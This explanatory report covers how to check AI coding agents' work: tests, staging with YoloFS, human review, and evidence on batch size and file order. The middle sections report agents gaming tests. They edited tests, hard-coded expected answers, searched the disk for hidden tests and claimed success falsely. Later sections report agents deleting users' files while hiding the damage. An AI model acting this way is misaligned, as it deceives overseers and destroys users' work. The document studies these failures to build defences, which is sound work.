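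The agents had a single attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would, which made the review harsher than ordinary work, though METR made it more lenient by asking maintainers to ignore missing tests. The maintainers also had no working linter, a tool that checks style and common mistakes. A project's usual checks might have caught some of the problems with standards before a person reviewed the code.

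The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and OpenAI has since abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that the problems or their solutions may have been in models' training data.

### Newer models and stricter standards

The closest later evidence comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks that open-source maintainers built from their own projects. The benchmark grades whether a change works, stays within its scope, includes useful tests and follows the project's conventions. A change scores zero if it has any fault that a maintainer would reject it for.

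One task is to add a function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The function currently prints to the error stream too, so the output is correct and a test of it would pass. If someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will go to the new destination. Under the maintainer's criteria, this is a reason to reject the change.

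Opus 4.8 had the highest score when the first benchmark launched in June 2026, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on a revised version of that benchmark and 45.5% on a new edition with larger tasks and stricter criteria. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% and 42.8%.

These figures are weighted scores, so 45.5% does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes. They also combine two problems that METR measured separately: code that fails its tests, and code that passes them but is unacceptable for other reasons. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the subject. The scores suggest that the newest models still often fall short of what maintainers want, but nobody has repeated METR's experiment with those models.

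In live projects, agents' pull requests often fail for simpler reasons. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study by Abujadallah and colleagues in which projects rejected 46.41% of the fixes agents proposed. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites another, by Ehsani and colleagues, in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicated work, and failing builds or tests. Running the checks before asking for a review would catch failing builds and tests before they reach reviewers, but it would not detect that another contributor has already fixed the same bug.

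Much less is known about how such checks change the content of human review. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* points out that several large studies of agents' pull requests record outcomes such as merging, but none measures what reviewers raise in their comments. Reviewers who no longer have to report broken builds may spend the time saved on design and purpose, or they may simply approve sooner.

### When an agent works towards the test

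Tests are weaker evidence when the agent's goal is to pass them. Developers often tell an agent to keep working until the tests pass, and AI companies use passing tests as a reward in training. An agent can then pass the tests without doing the work they are meant to check, which researchers call reward hacking.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written description, for example by changing one expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. An agent could pass the tests only by breaking these instructions.

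On multi-file tasks taken from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when a single expected value was wrong. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, such as recognising the test's input and returning the expected answer, or counting calls to a function so that it could return a different result for the same input the second time. One trick was to return an object that compares as equal to anything.

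These rates come from 2025 models and do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave newer frontier models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find it, either by searching the project's history for the official fix or by searching the disk for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems.

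An agent can also pass the tests without obvious cheating and still leave the software broken. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as three separate database commands. Hidden tests combined the features, as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the runs with Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests.

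The gap tended to be larger in larger programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, and that is hard to excuse, but an agent that builds each feature properly and fails to connect them may just have done poor work. The distinction matters less to someone deciding whether to trust a passing test suite, because the tests give the same false assurance in both cases.

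### Protecting the tests

The simplest protection is to make the tests read-only, or to restore the original versions before the final run. Zhong and colleagues found this especially effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It does not stop an agent from recognising a test's input and returning the expected answer.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks because they had less information. A team can compromise by showing the agent some tests and keeping others for the final check. Given what Gui's models searched, the hidden tests have to be kept off the agent's machine entirely. Careful isolation can work. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, agents tried to game the checks in 15 of 20 audited tasks, but no attempt earned a reward.

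The team should also run the final tests itself, because an agent's claim to have finished is poor evidence that it solved the task. Jarmak reports that one model submitted work in every trial of an experiment but, according to an external check, had solved the task in only 44% of them.

A strict instruction to stop and report faulty tests cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on small, single-function tasks, but stricter wording only cut it from 66% to 54% on the multi-file tasks. Letting the agent end a multi-file task by flagging it for human intervention worked better, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

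This matters for any blocking check that returns failed work to the agent. Across the models Zhong and colleagues tested, allowing repeated submissions raised average honest success from 80% to 83% and average cheating on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. Limiting retries and then escalating to a person sacrifices a little honest success to prevent some of the cheating.

Another remedy is to flag every edit to a test for the reviewer, but legitimate changes often need new or revised tests, as Google's migrations did. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), 1,500 of 4,882 agent pull requests modified existing tests. A rule that flagged such edits would fire on 31% of the pull requests, or 55% if it also flagged new tests, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore it.

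A narrower rule could flag deleted tests, skipped tests and changed expected results. It would also have to cover stored sample data and saved outputs, which *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists among the things an agent can alter to make a test pass. Running the original tests alongside the edited ones would narrow the search further. If an old test fails and its new version passes, the reviewer can check whether the task called for that difference.

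New tests need a different check, since an agent can write one that would pass whatever the code did. FrontierCode runs the agent's tests on the unrepaired code and requires them to fail. This takes little compute and needs no model to judge the result. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, found that in most fixes people had merged, the tests also passed on the code before the repair, so they would not meet this requirement.

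This is partly expected, because a fix for slow code should leave the program's output unchanged, and an ordinary test checks only the output. Such a test therefore provides no evidence that the code became faster. Only one fix in nine included a performance test, and about a third of the performance tests and benchmarks used a toy workload. A reviewer would learn more from a measurement on realistic data that they can rerun on the code before and after the change.

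## Holding file changes back for one review at the end

An agent could fix a bug and pass every test but also delete the user's documents, because the tests show little about what else it changed on the computer. The research system YoloFS guards against this with staging. It lets each command run but keeps the changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them.

YoloFS is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores files and controls access to them, so it can record every change, whichever command made it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, presented at the operating-systems conference SOSP in 2026, describes YoloFS and the study of damaged files that led to it.

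### What 290 reports of misuse have in common

The researchers collected 290 public reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blog posts and a national database of software vulnerabilities. The reports covered 13 agent products, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

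The reports include 158 cases of confirmed harm and another 49 of demonstrated attacks. Agents overwrote files in 44% of these 207 cases and deleted them in 39%. The other 17% involved leaked secrets such as passwords and keys. The harm reached outside the project folder in 42% of cases. One agent copied the empty placeholders that Apple's iCloud had left on a computer, then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents.

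Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Recovery was easy in 31% and took substantial effort in 29%. People are more likely to report a wiped drive than a file they restored in a minute, so 40% is probably too high for agents' mistakes in general. However, damage that people don't notice goes unreported, and the agent often gives no warning. In 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it made false claims about what it had done.

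Approval prompts did little to prevent this because they show a command, not its effects. In one example, when asked to replace a single word in a file, Codex requested approval for a script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. The option to stop further prompts covered `sed -i`, which can edit any file the agent can write to.

Programmers' existing undo features cannot reverse every change an agent makes. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user message, but Anthropic warns that rewinding to one does not undo file changes made by shell commands, and usually does not undo edits by a second agent. Git covers only tracked files, and it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

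### A build command that alters a settings file

Suppose an agent runs `cargo build` to compile a Rust program, and one of the packages the program uses is malicious. The package's build script tries to read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers. It also alters the shell configuration, a settings file that takes effect whenever the user opens a terminal.

With YoloFS, the command starts without a prompt. When the script tries to read the key, YoloFS pauses it and prompts the user for permission to access that file, which the user refuses. The altered settings go into a staged copy, leaving the real file as it was. Once the command finishes, the agent receives a list of the changed files and the refused access. It detects the attack, returns to the state before the command and tries another package. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either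 commits them to the real files or discards them.

YoloFS stages changes without copying the whole disk. It copies a file when the agent first opens it for writing, and it records deletions and renames without touching the original. Only the user can commit the changes, but the agent sees them as if they were already committed, so compilers and other programs work normally.

YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command by default, so the agent can undo its latest command without discarding the whole session. The user can still inspect the undone changes, and the agent can return to them. In a test that involved building and editing the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary filesystem, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

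The prompt about the SSH key comes from a feature called progressive permission. Each file or folder can have one of five rules: allow everything, allow only reading, ask before writing, ask before any access, or deny everything. A folder's rule applies to its contents unless a more specific rule overrides it. The user does not have to write all the rules in advance. When the agent needs a file that requires a decision, the user can answer for that one access or make the answer permanent. YoloFS refuses the access if no answer comes in time.

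These rules apply to files, whereas standing approvals such as `Bash(python:*)` apply to commands, so a permanent "no" for the SSH key holds whether the agent uses `cat`, a Python script or a program inside a malicious package.

Another problem with holding changes back for longer is that someone may edit the real files in the meantime. YoloFS leaves conflicts between sessions to other tools. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that compares three versions of each file before a commit: the one the agent started from, the current real file and the agent's copy. The system also merges in changes by other agents and can run a compiler check on the result. If one agent has renamed a function that another still calls by its old name, the check fails, and the errors go back to the agent before any real file changes.

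### Eight self-corrections in eleven tasks

To test whether seeing the effects helps an agent, the researchers built 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. A code formatter deleted documentation, for example, and a packaging command deleted the source code. Some of the commands were readable scripts, some called a chain of other scripts, and three were compiled programs without source code. The agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, was not specifically told to look for damage.

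With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 of the 11 tasks. In one task, a tool that should only have checked the code deleted two files. The agent remarked that "this seems unusual for a linting tool" and reversed the change. Without YoloFS, Claude Code and Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the remaining one, which was a different task for each. Gemini let the damage happen in 9 and failed to run the command in 2. Codex asked to run the commands outside its sandbox, but the prompts did not reveal the damage.

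The agent accepted the damage in the remaining three tasks because it looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original folder. An installer replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and a tool for fixing configuration files reset them. YoloFS kept these changes staged, so a user could still have rejected them.

YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* counts all 11 tasks as damage caught, which is too generous. No person reviewed the three remaining cases, and a person might also accept them. The agent had removed the obvious damage and left damage that looked plausible, just as a blocking check leaves the harder faults for the next reader. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file stood out. In a session with hundreds of changes, both the agent and the user could overlook a deletion.

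The researchers then measured how often routine work interrupts the user. Each of 112 tasks required one file operation inside or outside the project, such as copying a file or deleting a folder. A program answered every permission prompt by allowing the action and, where possible, choosing not to be asked again.

| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
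| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS reduced interactions compared with plain Claude Code mainly for work inside the project, where it needed none and Claude Code averaged 0.8. Outside the project, the difference was small (0.9 against 1.1). Codex did as well as YoloFS because its sandbox also lets the agent edit the project freely, but those edits go straight to the real files. The tasks included deletions that the user had requested, so the 99% success rate also suggests that the agent rarely undid legitimate changes.

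These counts leave out the final review, because the researchers counted only interactions the agent needed to continue. If every task ended with its own review, YoloFS would need 1.4 interactions per task, more than plain Claude Code. If one review covered ten tasks, it would need 0.5. The reduction therefore depends on grouping a fair amount of work into each review. Claude Code would probably also need fewer interactions in auto mode, which the comparison did not include.

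### Effects that need a check beforehand

Staging can restore a deleted file, but it cannot undo the leak of a password. Leaks accounted for 17% of the harm in the reports, so YoloFS prompts the user before a program can read a sensitive file. This protection depends on the access rules. If the user allows free access to the project folder and keeps a password there, a malicious script can read the password without a prompt and send it over the network, which YoloFS does not control.

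Agents also change things other than files, and DAPLab's *statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026) lists running programs, local databases and browser state as examples. DAPLab's StateFork software gives developers a common way to snapshot and restore an agent's whole environment. Developers can then undo changes inside that environment, but not effects outside it, such as an email that has reached someone else's inbox.

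*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles actions on outside services according to whether they can be undone. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then tries to send a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it sends the email.

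In a test with 1,000 emails, Atomix sent all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones. This result depends on someone classifying each tool correctly. If a tool that sends money is marked as reversible, Atomix will run it immediately and try to undo the payment afterward. Atomix also does not check whether an email is correct, so a message to the wrong customer still goes out if the rest of the job succeeds. A team can add a check or a human approval just before the held actions are released.

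Some actions can't wait for the final review because the agent needs their results to continue. It can write the rest of a report while an email is queued, but it can't act on a reply until the email has been sent and answered. Payments, messages and calls that expose private data therefore still need a decision before they happen, which may interrupt the work.

### Can people find the errors in a finished task?

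YoloFS's evaluation did not test whether users make good decisions at the final review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (February 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies that come closer to testing this. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and keeps a log of its steps with explanations and screenshots.

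In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time: adding a pizza to a shopping cart, collecting tuna recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task, not counting attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

The errors were small but changed the result. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and several had doubts that they did not follow up. One said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after noticing that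 the agent was not using the aquarium's official website.

These failures were partly due to the agent, which the participants could also steer. The second study isolated the review by showing people a finished task and asking whether the answer was correct. It compared three summaries, each with the full log available.

- A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers.
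- A short text linked its statements to screenshots. Participants recognised 52%.
- A specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 65%, but took longest overall, at almost nine minutes per task.

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are more useful. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A list of steps can look sensible even when the agent made a mistake in carrying one out, and the flowchart showed little except the steps.

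For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the log and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the usual display and four with the redesigned one, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Usual display | Redesigned display |
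|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time per judgement | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

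The catch rate was 54% with either display, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Participants who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, which is a convenience if a larger study finds the same.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the usual display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so their doubt could have prompted them to look again. With the redesigned display, they were slightly more sure of the wrong answers. People accepted only 11 wrong answers under each display, but a summary that removes justified doubt could do harm even while it saves time.

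The green check marks beside completed requirements may have contributed. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's log, so if the agent had wrongly logged a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a check mark beside it.

The filesystem produces YoloFS's list of changes, so if a command deletes a folder, the deletion appears whether or not the agent mentions it. But a reviewer can't tell from the list that a number in a new spreadsheet is wrong. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) applies staging to office documents and shows changes in a form suited to each type of file, such as cells in a spreadsheet or slides in a presentation. This makes an altered price easier to find, though the reviewer still has to know or look up the right one.

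The 54% rate would probably be lower in everyday work. Participants knew their job was to judge the answers, spent almost four minutes on each, and could search the web. Half of the answers they saw were wrong, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. Several said they would not put in as much effort in daily life. The rate is still far higher than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, but the tasks were too different to attribute the gap to the later point of review.

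A more recent experiment found the same mix of confidence and missed errors among programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed. When the checks passed despite a defect, participants often missed it while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

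For a staged session, this suggests that the final review should begin with visible warnings about changes that software can detect, such as a deletion the user never requested or an edit to a settings file outside the project. The three tasks that YoloFS left to the user show the limit of this approach. Software could warn that the installer had replaced the project's settings, but the user would still need to know that the old settings mattered.

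## How grouping, batch size and order affect what reviewers find

A staged session ends with one review of everything the agent changed. Grouping the changes saves set-up time, but the saving isn't worthwhile if reviewers find fewer faults than they would by reviewing each change separately. Several experiments on code review are relevant to this question, and the best evidence on long batches comes from specialists who read dozens of breast X-rays at a time. All the experiments predate today's coding agents, so applying their results to agents' work requires some inference.

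### One pull request or two

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) asked 28 people, 12 of them professional developers and the rest students, to review two changes to a small Java version of Pac-Man. One change gave an enemy new behaviour, and the other moved a method shared by all the enemies into their parent class. Together the changes covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted bugs. Half the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received them in two.

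| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and di Biase and colleagues did not adjust for testing several outcomes. In one false alarm, a reviewer of the combined pull request objected that only one enemy class used a certain method, when the others used it too. A mistake like this does more harm when an agent receives the comment, since the agent may change correct code to comply with it.

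With 14 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on the number of bugs found. Participants also reviewed a change small enough to read in a quarter of an hour. Separating unrelated work may matter more in a session with hundreds of edits, but the result doesn't show that. It does suggest that separation adds little reviewing time, because two reviews took no longer than one.

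### Larger changes get less time per line

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested the effect of size more directly in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. Fifty people, nearly all professional developers, reviewed three changes to a text editor that none of them had worked on. The last row of the table is calculated from the averages.

| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
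|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Bugs | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Share of bugs found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Average time | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
| Time per line | 16 seconds | 3 seconds | 7 seconds |

Because the changes contained different bugs, Baum and colleagues also compared bugs of one type, calls that pass two values in the wrong order. Participants found the one in the small change 76% of the time. They found the two in large change A 36% and 32% of the time when it was the first large change they reviewed.

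Everyone reviewed the small change first, when they were freshest. But tiredness doesn't seem to explain the drop for swapped values, because participants caught them about as often in the second large review as in the first. Counting bugs of all kinds, participants found an average of 3.7 in the first large review and 3.0 in the second, which took them 21 minutes on average instead of 30. Another 37 people gave up during the large reviews, so those who finished were probably more patient than the average developer.

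Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the large changes overloaded reviewers or discouraged them from trying as hard. The time spent per line fits the second explanation at least as well as the first, and total time spent had the strongest link with the number of bugs found of any factor they measured. If effort is the problem, a reviewer who spends the same half-hour on a group of 40 edits as on a group of 10 will miss more, even with a good memory.

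People who scored higher on a test of working memory tended to find more of the bugs that a reviewer can find only by combining several parts of the code, though the correlation was modest (0.24). For other bugs, it was close to zero. This is a reason not to make every review as small as possible. For example, a reviewer can spot the swapped values only by seeing both the function's call and its definition, and each looks fine on its own if a tool puts them in separate reviews.

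*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) provides weaker evidence from a much larger sample of 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 projects. Each extra file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file in a ten-file pull request has about half the odds of receiving a comment that a file in a two-file one has.

Rahman and colleagues also looked for bugs that reviewers had missed. They counted a file as buggy if the next pull request to change it did so in a commit whose message contained a word such as "fix" or "error". The apparent bug rate was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with more than twenty. They suggest that very small pull requests give reviewers too little context, which is plausible. But their measure classed 57% of the files they analysed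 as having a missed bug, so it must pick up a great deal of ordinary revision. They also warn against treating ten files as an ideal size.

### The first file gets the most attention

Code review tools usually list files alphabetically. Slides by Bacchelli (2022) report that more than half of reviews began with the first file shown, and that almost 40% of moves between files were to the next one in the list.

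Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (*First Come First Served*, 2022) tested whether the order of files affects what reviewers find. In their study, 106 participants, mostly software developers, reviewed a change with five files of about 50 lines each. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half the participants. In one file, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received a discount, but the code left out level 2. In the other, a missing `break` statement added a second shipping charge to British orders.

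| | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount bug is unlikely to be chance, but the smaller one for the `break` bug could be. Position therefore affected detection of at least one kind of bug, even in a group of five short files. It may have mattered more for the discount bug because a reader has to compare that code with its written description, but can spot the missing `break` from the pattern of the surrounding lines. Participants also kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1.

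Most participants (73% for the discount bug) thought position had not influenced them. Telling reviewers to watch for fading attention is therefore unlikely to help much, and changing the order looks more promising.

Baum and colleagues compared orders that kept related code together against orders that scattered it. More participants found the scattered version complicated, and those who saw whole files in a sensible order tended to find more bugs per hour. But the differences were not statistically significant, and the study had fewer than the 60 participants it needed.

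Some files come last in any order. Fregnan and colleagues suggest showing the most problematic ones first, but they did not test this. For an agent's work, that could mean starting with deletions, changes to access rights and edits outside the project. The review tool should set the order by fixed rules, because an agent that names its own files influences where they appear in an alphabetical list.

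### What 1.2 million mammograms show about long batches

Developers in these experiments reviewed at most three changes, but breast screening provides evidence on much longer runs of cases. In England, two specialists separately read each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They usually work through a batch in one sitting. The trial protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes the work as "highly skilled, pressurised, repetitive and frequently intellectually unchallenging". All of that except "highly skilled" could also describe approving an agent's commands.

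Psychologists had good reason to expect detection to decline over time. Radar operators in the Second World War detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on watch, and many laboratory experiments have since found a similar drop, known as the vigilance decrement.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a remedy for fading attention at 46 screening centres. Their trial covered 1,194,147 women in 37,688 batches, with a median of 35 cases per batch. Two specialists read half of the batches in the same order and the other half in opposite orders, so that a woman whose mammograms came late for one reader came early for the other. If attention faded during a batch, reading in opposite orders should have increased the number of cancers found.

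Having the two readers review cases in opposite orders made no difference to cancer detection. They detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same. In most centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that prevented this.

Individual readers were also about as likely to detect a cancer in the fortieth case as in the first, but the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6% as they went on.

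The trial could not count cancers that both readers had missed. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, adding cancers that caused symptoms within three years of screening. As readers went through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers they detected stayed level, while the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

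This second analysis is observational, because readers chose when to take breaks. Readers who were getting tired may have stopped early, though the fall in recalls and reading time also appeared in sessions of similar length. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, did find a small decline in cancers detected, of 0.2 per 1,000 women (about 5%) over the first 100 cases. False alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 over the same cases. The study could not rule out that radiologists had put difficult cases aside for later.

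Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an observational study in which reading in one batch led to fewer recalls than reading case by case, with no change in cancers detected. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) found that seven readers at one centre recalled slightly more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. The 2024 analysis found that readers were also slower at the start of a session. Each new start therefore seems to slow readers down and produce false alarms, without helping them find more cancers.

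### A radiologist's batch and a developer's prompts

Despite the mammography results, developers may still lose attention when approving 200 commands in a row. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. Batch length may explain part of that decline, but not why the rate started at only about 17%.

English screening does far better, even though its targets are just as rare as those in the illustrative stream of 1,000 actions. In the 2024 data, screening detected 8,761 cancers, and another 2,046 were found within three years. About 1% of the women had a cancer that was found at screening or later, and screening caught 81% of these cancers. The readers' true catch rate was probably higher, because some of the later cancers would have been too small to see at the time of screening.

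Several differences could account for the gap:

- The readers are trained and monitored. Each must read at least 5,000 cases a year and compare their results with those of their peers. Two people read every case, and a third person or a group settles disagreements. A developer usually has no training in judging an agent's commands and never learns how many bad ones they approved.
- Their task is uniform. Every case raises the same question, and most of the evidence is in the images. A developer may have to judge a package installation, then a database query, then a deletion, and remember each time what the agent was doing.
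- Reading is the work they sat down to do. A permission prompt interrupts a developer who is doing something else, and refusing it delays the result they want.

The third difference may matter more than batch size. A specialist brings the task to mind once and keeps it there for half an hour or more. A developer who gets a prompt every few minutes has to do this each time, or more likely stops doing it and clicks "yes". Splitting 40 commands into 40 interruptions would keep every batch as short as possible but might still produce worse decisions than one reserved session. This is an inference, because mammograms and shell commands differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish it.

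Some evidence also supports letting reviewers choose when to take breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an airport study in which one group of baggage screeners worked for the usual 20 minutes, while another could work for up to an hour and take a break when they chose. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats. Letting reviewers decide when to stop may therefore be more useful than strictly limiting session length.

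### Why rare faults are easy to miss

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to this low-prevalence effect in visual search in 2005. Unlike fatigue, it depends on what people expect to find, so it can affect even a fresh searcher.

The 2024 mammography paper describes a model of search in which people give up sooner when targets are rare and need stronger evidence before they report one. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless item does not change. If the same happened to a developer approving commands, they would look at each prompt for less time, and they would dismiss a slightly odd command because the last 300 were fine.

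Reviewers can catch most problems even when problems are rare, as the 81% catch rate in screening shows. One reason may be that the specialists accept many false alarms. In the 2016 trial, only about one in five of the women recalled had cancer. Readers who start with such a low threshold can recall fewer women and mostly drop harmless cases, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think may explain their results. A reviewer who already refuses almost nothing has few false alarms to drop, so can't cut back in the same way without missing real problems.

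A clearing check should reduce the low-prevalence effect because it removes safe actions from the queue. In the illustrative stream, this made harmful actions about eight times as common in the queue. Yan found no gain in attention from a shorter queue, but that experiment did not test this effect because overreach was already common in it.

A blocking check has the opposite effect. In the same stream, it left the reviewer with one harmful action in about 500. Suppose this lowers the reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 20%. The check lets through 20% of the harmful actions and the reviewer misses 80% of those, so 16% get past both. That is worse than the 10% that would get through if the reviewer's catch rate stayed at 50%, but much better than the 50% the reviewer would miss alone.

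Even if harmful actions became so rare that the reviewer caught none of them, this check would still help, because only 20% would get through, compared with 50% without it. A weak check is riskier. If it stops only 20% of harmful actions and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 50% to 30%, then 56% get through, more than with no check at all. Harmful actions would be only slightly rarer than before, so such a large fall in the catch rate would have to come from misplaced trust in the check. Reviewers therefore need to know what a check covers, not just that a change passed it.

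Following the blocking check with a clearing check avoids most of the problem, because harmful actions then make up a slightly larger share of the queue than with no checks. Planting targets also makes them less rare. Airport security systems routinely add simulated threats to the X-ray images that screeners see. A coding tool could occasionally show a dangerous command that it would never run, then immediately tell the user whether they caught it. Adding 20 of these to the 1,000 actions would raise the apparent share of harmful ones from 1% to 2.9% and add 2% to the reading. It would also show each reviewer's catch rate.

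It's doubtful that this would help much. Users might find the tests irritating or learn to recognise them. Simulated threats haven't made airport screening reliable either. In one undercover operation, screeners missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives.

### Grouped dependency updates

Many programmers already review automated changes in groups when they update dependencies, the outside packages their software uses. GitHub's Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, look for new versions and open pull requests to install them. A project with a hundred packages can receive several of these requests a day, so both tools let a team combine updates.

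This Dependabot configuration defines two groups:

```yaml
groups:
  react:
    patterns: ["react", "react-dom"]
  dev-tools:
    dependency-type: "development"
    update-types: ["minor", "patch"]
```

The first group exists because the packages `react` and `react-dom` must be the same version. If the tool updated them in separate pull requests, each could fail its tests even though the updates work together. The second group combines small updates to tools that developers use but customers never run, such as code formatters. It leaves out major versions, which are the most likely to require changes to the project's own code.

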